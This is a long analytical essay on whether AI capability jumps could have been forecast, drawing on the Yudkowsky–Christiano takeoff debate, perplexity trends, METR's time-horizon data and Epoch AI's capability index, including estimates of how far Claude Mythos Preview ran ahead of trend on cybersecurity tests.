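In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano published a long debate on the internet forum LessWrong about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, thought the change could come with very little warning. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, expected a more gradual build-up. The argument about GPT-3 took place in the comments.

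Matthew Barnett, who wrote questions for the forecasting site Metaculus, posted a graph of record scores on the Penn Treebank benchmark that ended with GPT-3. He called GPT-3 a discontinuity, "but not a very shocking one", because ordinary progress would have reached the same point in another one or two years. He attributed much of the excitement to OpenAI's marketing, then withdrew the word "marketing" when others objected.

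Gwern Branwen replied that GPT-3's impact "had nothing whatsoever to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank". Branwen argued that GPT-3 mattered because the trend continued when many people expected larger models to stop improving, and because abilities appeared that nobody had predicted. Branwen had made a similar complaint about standard benchmarks in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The reply included an imaginary interview with a forecaster who can extend the perplexity line as far as anyone likes but cannot say at what point on it a model will learn from examples, write programs or break into computers.

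Branwen explained the smooth line as an average over hundreds or thousands of skills, which hides a sudden improvement in any one of them. Ganguli and colleagues gave a very similar explanation a year later.

Barnett answered that he was claiming only that someone who extended the trend in 2018 could have forecast a model with roughly GPT-3's measured performance. Branwen asked whether anyone had forecast in 2018 that a larger model would learn tasks from a few examples. Barnett knew of nobody, but thought this a much more specific question, and said that people rarely made such forecasts of any kind. The lack of a known forecast doesn't count against people who expected gradual progress, since making no forecast is different from making a wrong one, but it does count against the idea that they had known from the perplexity graph what was coming.

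Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate by the blogger Scott Alexander, uses invented numbers to show how perplexity can fall steadily while abilities jump. Perplexity starts at 100 and falls by one point a year. At 80 the models are useless, and a year later, at 79, they can take over the world.

### Milestones and bets

Yudkowsky said he cared little about a smooth graph of perplexity unless somebody could relate it to the abilities in Branwen's questions. He compared the argument to a shell game in which abilities jump, someone points to a different quantity that rose smoothly, and everyone is told to expect smooth progress in abilities. He wrote that people want to know about milestones, which are often hard to define even afterwards. His example was that GPT-3 had become useful through prompting alone. He admitted that statements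 like this are hard to bet on.

Christiano found this unconvincing. He was willing to forecast how much people would pay for AI, the jobs it would do and its scores on existing benchmarks, and Yudkowsky could name other quantities if he thought these were the wrong ones. "If you can't propose anything, I'm skeptical," Christiano wrote. He added that forecasters usually extend trends in the tasks they care about, not in perplexity.

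Barnett made a related objection. He found it a bit suspicious that the things said to jump were hard to measure, while those that were easy to measure moved smoothly. He also said he was being asked to believe that GPT-3 had broken trends, but had not been shown what earlier progress looked like.

The suspicion is reasonable, but part of the pattern has an innocent explanation. A test builds up a long record only if early systems can score on it, which favours measures that improve gradually. Another commenter, Edouard Harris, pointed out that arithmetic ability had jumped even though it is easy to measure. Without scores from earlier models, Branwen could not show that learning from examples had jumped ahead of a trend, and Barnett could not rule it out.

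A commenter called Vaniver suggested another measure, revenue from selling access to language models. If GPT-3 was the first such product to succeed, revenue had been zero for years and then began to rise. Someone could have predicted this from the Penn Treebank line only if they knew how low perplexity had to be before customers would pay. Barnett replied that every new product goes from no revenue to some, and that he expected the curve to look continuous afterwards.

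Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found that they disagreed about whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more and Christiano at about 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's side, since he had given the result at least twice the probability that Christiano had. It isn't much of a test of perplexity, because neither of them used it. Christiano had planned to draw rough trend lines through scores on theorem-proving tests, but he warned that there was hardly any record to extrapolate from.

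### The missing premise

Barnett's own claim was narrow, but a reader could easily take his graph as evidence about GPT-3's abilities, by reasoning like this:

1. Perplexity improved smoothly, apart from a jump of a year or two at GPT-3.
2. What a model can do depends on its perplexity.
3. Therefore, what models can do also improved smoothly, apart from a jump of a year or two at GPT-3.

The conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, that equal falls in loss bring roughly equal gains in ability. In symbols, if an ability is some function f of the loss, then:

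yearly gain in ability ≈ steepness of f × yearly fall in loss

A steady fall in loss produces a steady gain in ability only if the slope of f is about the same throughout. The next table gives an invented example in which loss falls by 0.1 in an ordinary year, but by 0.25 from the second year's model to the third's. One ability rises in a straight line as loss falls, and the other follows an S-shaped curve, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(20 × (loss − 3))).

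| | Loss | Straight-line ability | S-curve ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3.30 | 30% | 0.25% |
| Year 2 | 3.20 | 40% | 1.8% |
| Year 3 | 2.95 | 65% | 73% |
| Year 3 model against a linear trend | 1.5 years early | 1.5 years early | 45 years early |

The S-curve ability can jump even if loss doesn't. If the third model's loss had stayed on trend, at 3.10, the model would have scored 12% on this ability, which is still 5.5 years early.

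Perplexity can still be used to estimate how early the abilities arrived. If loss had kept falling by 0.1 a year, it would have reached 2.95 a year and a half later. If both abilities depend on loss alone, they would then have matched the third model's scores, so that model brought them forward by 1.5 years, whatever the shape of the curve. The 45 years are the lead over a straight line through the ability's own earlier scores. Barnett's estimate indicates roughly how long the world would have waited for GPT-3's abilities at the ordinary pace, but not how sharply those abilities rose or whether anyone watching them would have seen the rise coming.

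The S-curve ability is also 1.5 years early on the log-odds scale, but only because this curve is exactly straight on that scale. Finding the right scale for a real ability would require earlier scores, which a newly measured ability doesn't have.

Barnett had an example where the extra premise seems to hold. Google had tested versions of a chatbot by asking people whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The average of the two ratings rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. Within the range Google tested, someone who knew only a new version's perplexity could have estimated its rating quite well. The line can't continue indefinitely, because the maximum rating is 100%.

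Arithmetic is the opposite case, because loss fell smoothly with size across the eight versions of GPT-3 while scores on three-digit addition stayed near zero and then rose sharply. Harris thought that arithmetic might well improve continuously over some range of loss. But developers enlarge their models in big steps, and most of the rise in GPT-3's scores came in one step. Barnett accepted that arithmetic might be an exception and expected such cases to be much rarer than cases like the chatbot.

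Forecasters can still predict a steep rise in ability if they know the shape of the curve beforehand. Vaniver's example was the board game Go, where players have Elo ratings calculated from their results. As a player goes from 400 points behind an opponent to 400 points ahead, the chance of winning under the rating formula rises from about 9% to about 91%. Anyone who extends a steady trend in a program's rating can therefore forecast a sudden run of wins against professionals. In 2020 nobody had a similar formula connecting perplexity to addition or to learning from examples.

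### Attempts to find the formula

Researchers have since tried to supply one. A common form is:

score = a × e^(c × x) + b

Here x is a model's error in predicting a chosen text, and a, b and c are constants fitted separately to each task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and sorted them by how scores changed as loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On each of the other 28, scores got worse, reversed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy to use, or rose suddenly.

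This result is worse for perplexity as a stand-in than Barnett expected, but it only partly fits Branwen's argument, because only the bursts are jumps. Perplexity is useless for reconstructing past performance both on tasks with bursts and on tasks with no trend, but a task with no trend isn't evidence of sudden progress. The count also comes from a single set of experiments, and the researchers say better methods may make more tasks predictable.

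The text used to measure loss can change the result. One study compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when it was measured on code in 100 programming languages. A trend in loss on the Penn Treebank's newspaper text has the same weakness, since another text might give different dates for the same ability.

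Small changes to the task can also affect the trend. Two research groups tested models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, using set-ups that differed in the number of answer options and in other ways. Lourie and colleagues found a clean trend in one group's results, but in the other group's results, scores changed direction as loss fell.

The premise that ability depends on perplexity has better support. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same perplexity, even when they differ in size, design and how they split text into tokens. The paper relies on this result more than it tests it. It also notes that the abilities at a given perplexity may still be hard to predict. Two models with equal perplexity may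 both be able to add, for example, but that doesn't show at what perplexity models begin to add. Du and colleagues' loss thresholds suggest that on some tests the ability begins abruptly.

The condition about training data makes it hard to establish a trend over time. OpenAI trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 on different collections of text, and most of the other models on Barnett's graph came from other developers. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) similarly points out that the same amount of computing power can produce different task scores when the training text differs.

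Even the smooth fall in loss takes careful tuning to see in small models. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 paper reports training models of 4 to 34 million weights with many combinations of settings, such as how fast the weights change during training. When the researchers kept the best of only 4 combinations at each size, they saw no regular relation between size and loss. When they kept the best of 256, they could predict the loss of larger models accurately. Good settings were easier to find for larger models. A bend in an old perplexity record may therefore reflect how thoroughly developers tuned their models in a given year.

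Average loss also leaves out information. Two models can have the same average while one is better at common words and the other at rare names or numbers. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast a model's scores on 66 tasks from its earlier scores on the task and the probabilities it gave to individual words. Given the first fifth of a training run, the network predicted later scores with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. S-shaped curves based on average loss were off by 3.6 points, even when given the true future loss. The curves' errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on new runs of familiar ones. A curve fitted to recent models could therefore be a poor guide to what a model from 2018 would have scored.

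Hu and colleagues also trained one version of their network on earlier task scores alone and another on those scores plus average loss. The version without loss had the smaller error on eight of the ten main tasks. When a task has its own record of earlier scores, adding average loss seems to improve forecasts little and can even make them worse. The abilities that surprised people in 2020 had no such record, so researchers turned to perplexity.

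## Rebuilding the past by testing older and smaller models

If nobody tested older models for an ability when they were new, researchers can sometimes run the test later, on those models or on substitutes. OpenAI's eight versions of GPT-3 offer quick substitutes, because some of the small ones are close in size to the largest models of 2019 and early 2020.

### Small models as stand-ins for old ones

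Brown and colleagues list the record sizes for language models before GPT-3 as 1.5, 8, 11 and 17 billion weights. The next table assigns each of those models the three-digit addition score of the GPT-3 version closest in size.

| Date | Largest model | Weights, billions | Nearest GPT-3 version, billions | Sums right, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.55 |
| August 2019 | Nvidia's Megatron-LM | 8 | 6.7 | 0.90 |
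| October 2019 | Google's T5 | 11 | 13 | 8.4 |
| February 2020 | Microsoft's Turing-NLG | 17 | 13 | 8.4 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 | 175 | 80.2 |

Turing-NLG only ties with T5, so T5 set the last record before GPT-3. Between GPT-2 and T5, the score rose about 12 points a year. At that rate, GPT-3's gain of 71.8 points would have taken about six years, but it took seven months, so GPT-3 came about five and a half years early. On an exponential trend, it wasn't early. The score had grown 15-fold in eight months, and another 9.5-fold rise would have taken between six and seven months. With only the first GPT and GPT-2 as earlier points, the linear estimate was 134 years, so including the models between GPT-2 and GPT-3 changes it greatly.

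Part of the jump now occurs at T5. T5's score came more than ten years early on a linear trend based on the slow rise from GPT-2 to Megatron-LM, and two years early on an exponential one. AI Impacts generally kept the old trend after a single discontinuity, and on that linear trend GPT-3 would be about a hundred years early. But the slow rise is only seven more correct answers out of 2,000, far too few to estimate a rate.

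The matching is also coarse, because T5 is given the score of a slightly larger model and Turing-NLG is given the score of a slightly smaller one. Interpolating between the tested sizes on the log-odds scale gives the four old models scores of about 0.6%, 1.7%, 4.9% and 12%. The resulting record has no sudden step at T5, and GPT-3 appears about four months earlier than expected from an exponential trend drawn from the record's first point to its last.

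All these figures probably overstate what the old models could do. OpenAI trained every version of GPT-3, including the smallest, on 300 billion tokens of text. GPT-2's training data was 40 gigabytes, very roughly ten billion tokens, though training can go through the same text many times. A small model from 2020 therefore had advantages over a model of the same size from 2019. T5 is an even worse match, because Google trained it to fill gaps in text and then fine-tuned it for particular tasks. It might not have been able to use a prompt containing 50 solved sums.

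If the old models' real scores were lower, GPT-3's gain was larger than the table suggests. For example, halving the scores for GPT-2 and T5 leaves the past exponential growth rate unchanged but puts GPT-3 nearly two months ahead of the trend instead of on it. If GPT-2's score is much more inflated than T5's, however, past growth was faster than the table suggests, and GPT-3 could be behind the trend.

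Two of the four models need no substitute. OpenAI and Google published the weights of GPT-2 and T5, so anyone can test them on the actual sums.

### Old models on new tasks

Retrospective testing means running old models on a test made after their release. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, used it to build a record of how models perform on software work, going back to 2019. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which measures each model's time horizon at the usual 50% success rate.

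METR first needed to know how long its 170 tasks take people. It paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to make timed attempts at most of them. The timings came from more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

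Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which is the S-shaped curve that log-odds produce:

log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The formula has the same form as the one behind Epoch AI's mathematics index, except that the difficulty of a task is based on timing the task rather than on the models' results.

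Horizons for 80% success were about one-fifth as long as those for 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% success would therefore complete about 80% of 12-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetrical, about 20% of five-hour tasks.

Real results don't always follow the curve. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post, cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes even though it completed nearly 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours. It failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. The post also objects that people were drawing large conclusions from just 14 tasks.

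Finally, the researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. The horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. It rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025.

### Tasks that take a few seconds

METR could not have measured a horizon for GPT-2 with its existing tasks, because even the shortest took a person about a minute. If a model fails every task, its curve never crosses 50%, so METR wrote 66 much shorter tasks called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA). They take a person between 1 and 30 seconds and represent single steps in a programmer's work. In one, the model chooses which of four files is most likely to contain a password, with options including "credentials.txt" and "main.py". In others, it fills in a missing word of code, does a bit of arithmetic, or picks the team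 that should deal with an alert.

These tasks brought GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the floor, at about 2 and 9 seconds.

A researcher who writes easy tasks to get a score from GPT-2 could well choose ones that suit it. METR's staff wrote the tasks before any model had tried them, and developed the prompt on a separate set of tasks. They also built a web page for timing people, because the usual set-up adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds, which is too much error for a two-second task.

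Two weaknesses remain. Many of the questions are multiple choice, and the formula above doesn't account for guessing, so lucky guesses may explain some of GPT-2's 2-second horizon. Success rates also drop abruptly between the short tasks and the long ones, and GPT-3.5's horizon of 36 seconds falls in the gap between them, where METR had almost no tasks.

### Why GPT-2's exact score hardly matters, and when it does

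METR checked the long trend by estimating growth from 2023 to 2025 without the short tasks. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that this rate was within 11% of the 2019 to 2025 rate. In the later version, it is about 20% faster. Either way the rates are similar, but the check doesn't test GPT-2 or GPT-3, which can't get a useful score without the short tasks. The check shows only that the old models' results are consistent with extending the recent trend backwards.

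In a later note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, acknowledged that the error bars are "super wide" without the short tasks, and that these tasks are of lower quality than some easy non-software benchmarks, such as the GSM8K word problems. Kwa argued that it makes little difference to the slope whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 or 3 seconds, provided that the test isn't badly biased.

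The arithmetic supports Kwa. Going from 2 seconds to 110 minutes takes 11.7 doublings, and o3 came out 74 months after GPT-2, so the average doubling time is 6.3 months. It would be 5.4 months if GPT-2 started at 0.5 seconds, and 6.7 months if it started at 3 seconds. A sixfold uncertainty about GPT-2 changes the doubling time by only about a fifth because the range from GPT-2 to o3 is so wide.

The same reasoning applies to many errors in the human timings. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks with few or no timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were far less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. The analysis did not test for bias from stronger professionals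 taking the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

However, the years-of-progress calculation uses only the slope before the advance, and for an early model that slope is based on two or three points, including GPT-2. The horizon doubled 2.2 times in the 15 months from GPT-2 to GPT-3. This is almost exactly the long-run pace, but nearly all of the long-run trend comes from models released after GPT-3. GPT-3 still has no prior trend, because only GPT-2 comes before it. GPT-3.5 is the first model that can be compared with a prior trend, and it came about eight months later than that trend predicted. GPT-4 is the first apparent jump, and the size of that jump changed when METR revised its tasks.

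### The revision of January 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the task set from 170 to 228. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored, and changed another 53. METR also moved to different testing software and gave new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

The estimate for the original GPT-4 fell by 35%, from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. The estimate for the version released in November 2023 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below the old 95% interval of 4.0 to 16.1. Estimates for recent models rose, GPT-5's by 55%. These changes shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which leads to a slightly different trend.

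The next table shows how this affects the GPT-4 comparison. The past rate is the average from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, using three possible values for GPT-2 and the original value for GPT-3.5.

| GPT-2's horizon, seconds | Doubling time from GPT-2 to o3, months | GPT-4 ahead of trend, original estimate | GPT-4 ahead of trend, revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 7 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 6.3 | 16 months | 11 months |
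| 3 | 6.7 | 21 months | 14 months |

The second column barely changes, as Kwa argued, while the estimates of the jump range from 3 to 21 months. GPT-4 was early in every case, but we can't tell from the record whether it was a small step ahead or nearly two years of progress.

METR joined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new ones instead of rerunning those models on the new tasks. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, the figure METR's later data had already given. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both trends use the same earliest points.

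The faster recent rate also weakens the check that METR made in 2025. Extending a 131-day doubling time backwards from GPT-4's revised 3.5 minutes puts GPT-2 at less than a tenth of a second, but the measured value is at least twenty times that. Someone who had only recent models and extended their trend into the past would now badly underestimate the early models.

### Harder tasks, faster doubling

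By early 2026 the strongest models could do most of the tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, described the test as nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Long tasks are expensive to write and to time. METR's January set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them. If its estimates for the others are consistently too high or too low, part of the recent acceleration could be due to that error.

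In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that horizons double about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. At that pace, doubling the record represents about 3.6 months of progress, about half as much as on the 2025 trend.

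### Whether a tenfold rise always means the same thing

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes the task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models by letting the relation between human time and difficulty bend to fit the results.

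The relation was close to a straight line over most of the range, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A typical half-hour task was only slightly harder for models than a typical two-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves also predicted success better than METR's on tasks not used in the fitting.

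METR's recordings suggest one reason for the flat stretch. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This time counts toward the task's length, even if it makes the task no harder for a model.

The flat stretch may also explain why GPT-4's estimates were so unstable. Where success hardly changes with task length, a small change in the results moves the 50% point a long way. A 57% fall in the horizon of a model like GPT-4 may therefore correspond to a very small difference in ability.

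Nguyen and Fithian's results also give some support to the overall trend. They estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and their rescaled estimates almost matched METR's original horizons. METR's graph may be a good record of general strength on these tasks even where its minutes are wrong. The direct ability estimates are safer for the years-of-progress calculation, since a trend in minutes can jump just because a model crossed the flat stretch.

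Errors in task times distort the trend more over a narrower range. METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, where task lengths are estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. The horizon seemed to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. METR found that the estimates were especially low for the easiest repairs, which lowers the weak models' horizons and makes the trend too steep.

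### Missing models and unsuitable tests

Researchers outside the developer can no longer test some old models. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 by the time METR wanted to test them. METR instead tested davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI advertised as equivalent replacements, and plotted the results at the originals' release dates. The 9 seconds that METR shows for May 2020 is therefore the result of a model released in 2023. If that model was better than the original, the result overstates GPT-3's ability.

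Early models could also process very little text at once. GPT-2's limit was 1,024 tokens, half of GPT-3's. The SWAA questions fit easily within that limit, but several hours of commands, error messages and program files do not, so an early model could fail a long task for lack of room even if it had the skill for every step. Such a failure shows what the model could do at the time, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model had learned to program.

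METR's usual software is another difficulty, because it is designed for models that can call tools, such as a command line, and respond to the results. Testing GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required significant changes to it, one reason METR gave for leaving models out of the January revision. The set-up also affects results for models that can use tools. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with METR's old software and 6.0 with the new. The difference in its success rate was statistically significant, and METR took this as a sign that the old set-up suited GPT-4o slightly better. A set-up developed for the models of 2026 could likewise make progress look faster than it was.

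The short tasks may also measure a different ability from the long ones. Choosing the file that contains a password takes one step, while a task of several hours requires making a plan, carrying out a series of actions and recovering when one fails. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model and found that in 12 of them it kept repeating an action that didn't work. Only 2 of 32 failures by o1, a later model, were of this kind, even though o1 was failing at harder tasks. Much of the progress between the two models was therefore in a skill that a one-step question cannot test.

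The models tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73, which is some evidence for a single underlying ability. But GPT-2's score of 2 seconds comes from the short tasks alone. It may fairly measure how well GPT-2 chose files and completed lines of code in 2019, while its ability to carry out a long piece of work was still too low to measure.

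## Putting old and new tests on one scale: the case of Claude Mythos Preview

METR could compare models from 2019 with models from 2025 because they were all tested on the same kinds of task. Most published scores can't be compared this way, because developers lose interest in a benchmark once their models get nearly everything right, and old models are rarely tested on the harder one that replaces it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines these scattered scores without rerunning any tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, sets out the method, which it describes as stitching different tests together on a single scale.

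### From many tests to one number

The method gives each model one number, its capability, and each benchmark two numbers, its difficulty and its slope. It predicts scores with the same logistic curve as Epoch AI's mathematics index, but treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question:

log-odds of the score = slope × (capability − difficulty)

Suppose two tests, A and B, both have a slope of 1. An old model took only test A and scored 27%, which is a log-odds of −1. A new model took only test B and scored 73%, a log-odds of +1. These scores aren't directly comparable, but a third model, released between the other two, took both tests. It scored 88% on A and 27% on B, which are log-odds of +2 and −1.

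On test A, the middle model is 3 units above the old one. On test B, the new model is 2 units above the middle one. The new model is therefore 5 units above the old one, even though no single test was run on both. The middle model's scores also show that B is 3 units harder than A, so the old model should have scored about 2% on B, which is the kind of earlier score that is missing when an ability is newly measured.

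The slopes affect the result because a gap in capability equals the gap in log-odds divided by the slope. If test B had a slope of 2, the same scores would put the new model only 1 unit above the middle one. Three models are too few to determine the slopes. With many models and tests, a computer can search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores.

The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between those two models' scores.

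### What a score of zero adds

A score of zero has no log-odds, so by itself it can't determine a model's capability, only set an upper limit on it. Any capability far enough below the test's difficulty predicts a score close to zero. If a model fails all of 100 questions, the 3/n rule puts its true success rate below about 3%. On a test with a slope of 1, that means its capability is at least 3.5 units below the test's difficulty, but it could be 5 or 50 units below.

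One of the cybersecurity tests that Epoch AI collected in June 2026 has zeros of this kind. It requires a model to carry out a long simulated attack from start to finish. Claude Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%. The zeros don't show whether Gemini 3 Pro or Muse Spark is stronger, but other tests can. On the general index, they score 153.1 and 152.6 respectively, about five points below Opus 4.8.

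A perfect score, by contrast, gives only a lower limit on a model's ability. Mythos Preview scored 100% on one of Anthropic's own security tests, so that test can't show how far the model's ability exceeded the test's difficulty.

An index can therefore place old models that failed a new test completely, as long as they scored above zero on easier tests that other models also took. This assumes that a single number determines how well a model does on all the tests. If carrying out a long plan is a separate skill from answering short questions, the index would still give an old model a position on the scale, but the model's short answers would be weak evidence of what it would have done on the long task.

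### Three successes in ten attempts

AISI tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, on a simulated company network that a model must take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that the task would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

The number of successes gives no trend, because it was zero for every older model. For this reason, *How good is Mythos?*, a May 2026 blog post that compares the model with past trends, doesn't draw a trend from it. But Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, had completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt. Counting only finished attempts is a form of exact-match scoring, so Opus 4.6 got no credit for those steps. The best attempts don't give a trend either, because most of the older models had fewer attempts or fewer tokens.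 The post does draw a rough line for the average number of steps completed, based on a handful of points. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, were both slightly above that line.

Ten attempts are also very few. Suppose that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were equally good, and that three of their twenty attempts succeeded. The chance that all three successes went to Mythos Preview is:

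10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 ≈ 0.105

If there were no real difference between the models, a result of 3 to 0 in Mythos Preview's favour would still occur about 10% of the time. Researchers usually require a figure below 5% before they rule out luck. Adding the failures of weaker models would lower the 10%, but the relevant comparison is with the best earlier model.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and reported that it finished the 32-step network in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder network in 3 of 10. Epoch AI contrasts the result on the harder network with scores of zero for all other models. The first version also scored 3 of 10, but on the easier network.

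If the conditions were the same, luck alone would produce 6 successes to Opus 4.6's 0 only about 0.5% of the time, so the newer version was almost certainly better than Opus 4.6 at this task. GPT-5.5 finished the same network in 3 of 10 attempts. Luck alone would produce a lead of at least 6 to 3 about 18% of the time, so these attempts alone don't show which of the two was stronger.

### Four answers to one question

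Several people have combined results from other tests to estimate how far ahead of trend Mythos Preview was. *How good is Mythos?* fitted a straight line in log-odds to the earlier record scores on each of several cybersecurity tests, measured Mythos Preview's lead over each line, and took the median. Epoch AI used about fifteen cybersecurity tests to build an index like the ECI. These tests mostly measure whether a model can exploit known flaws in software, which is a different skill from finding new ones.

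The other two estimates concern general capability. Anthropic used its own version of the ECI, with a different set of tests, to argue that Mythos Preview had broken the earlier trend. The blog post also gives an estimated score for the model on the public index, which doesn't include it.

| Measure | Months ahead of trend | Range | Models behind the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled cyber tests, May | 0.75 | 90th percentile 2.6 | All developers |
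| Epoch AI's cyber index, June | 7 | 3 to 13 | All developers |
| Anthropic's own index | 5 to 7 | none stated | Anthropic only |
| Estimated score on the public ECI | about 1 | −1 to 3.7 | All developers |

In each case, the lead is how far the model scores above a fitted line, divided by the line's slope. The years-of-progress calculation starts from the last record instead, but this makes little difference on the public ECI. Mythos Preview's estimated score was 160.35. According to Epoch AI's data, the previous record was 158.55, set 33 days earlier. At 14 points a year, that gain would take about a month and a half, so Mythos Preview arrived about two weeks earlier than that rate would predict.

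### Why the two cyber estimates differ

The estimates of three weeks and seven months differ partly because they draw on different versions of the model. AISI's first tests and Microsoft's tests, which supplied much of the blog post's data, used an early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found this version very close to GPT-5.5. Epoch's seven-month estimate is for the stronger version Anthropic gave its partners in April. By the same method, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five months.

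The choice of tests matters at least as much. The blog post gave special weight to CyberGym, a large test on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Both scores were close to what the earlier trend predicted, and the post called this the strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI thinks these scores were already near the highest possible, because some of the test's questions are too vague to answer as intended.

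If Epoch AI is right, a small gap in scores could reflect a large gap in ability. If flawed questions limited even a perfect model to 85%, the two scores would be 97.8% and 96.2% of that ceiling, and the gap between them in log-odds would be six times as large as with a ceiling of 100%. Epoch AI assumed a ceiling of 95%, though it suspected that this was too high.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead on Epoch AI's index comes from large gains on a few tests, including two new ones with plenty of room left to improve. A median over separate tests gives such gains little weight. If five tests showed leads of 0, 0, 1, 6 and 8 months, the median would be one month, even if the first two showed no lead only because every strong model scored near the maximum.

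The result that most clearly set Mythos Preview apart, finishing the harder simulated network in three of ten attempts, affected neither estimate. The blog post came out before any model was known to have finished that network. Epoch AI knew of the three successes but had to leave them out, because its index uses the average share of steps completed and AISI had not published that figure for the new version. The three successes guarantee an average of at least 30%, but the other seven attempts could have added anywhere from nothing to almost 70 points, which is too wide a range to enter as a score.

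Epoch AI's figure is the better estimate for the model that partners received, because it uses that version and tests that could still distinguish between strong models. But it depends heavily on a few recent tests, and its range of 3 to 13 months covers anything from a modest step to more than a year of progress.

### Why the two general estimates differ

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview only with its own earlier models, which had been behind the leaders on the public index. When Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, it was about four points below Epoch AI's trend line for record scores, or nearly four months behind. Opus 4.6 was about two months behind in February 2026. If a developer's earlier models were two to four months behind the trend and its new one is a month ahead, the new model will look three to five months early compared with the earlier ones. That accounts for most of the difference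 between the two estimates.

Different tests may explain the rest. Anthropic's version scored Opus 4.6 at about 152.5, while the public index scored it at 155.2 at the time. In the blog post, converting Anthropic's scores to the public scale, using the models that appear on both, put Mythos Preview 1.6 months ahead.

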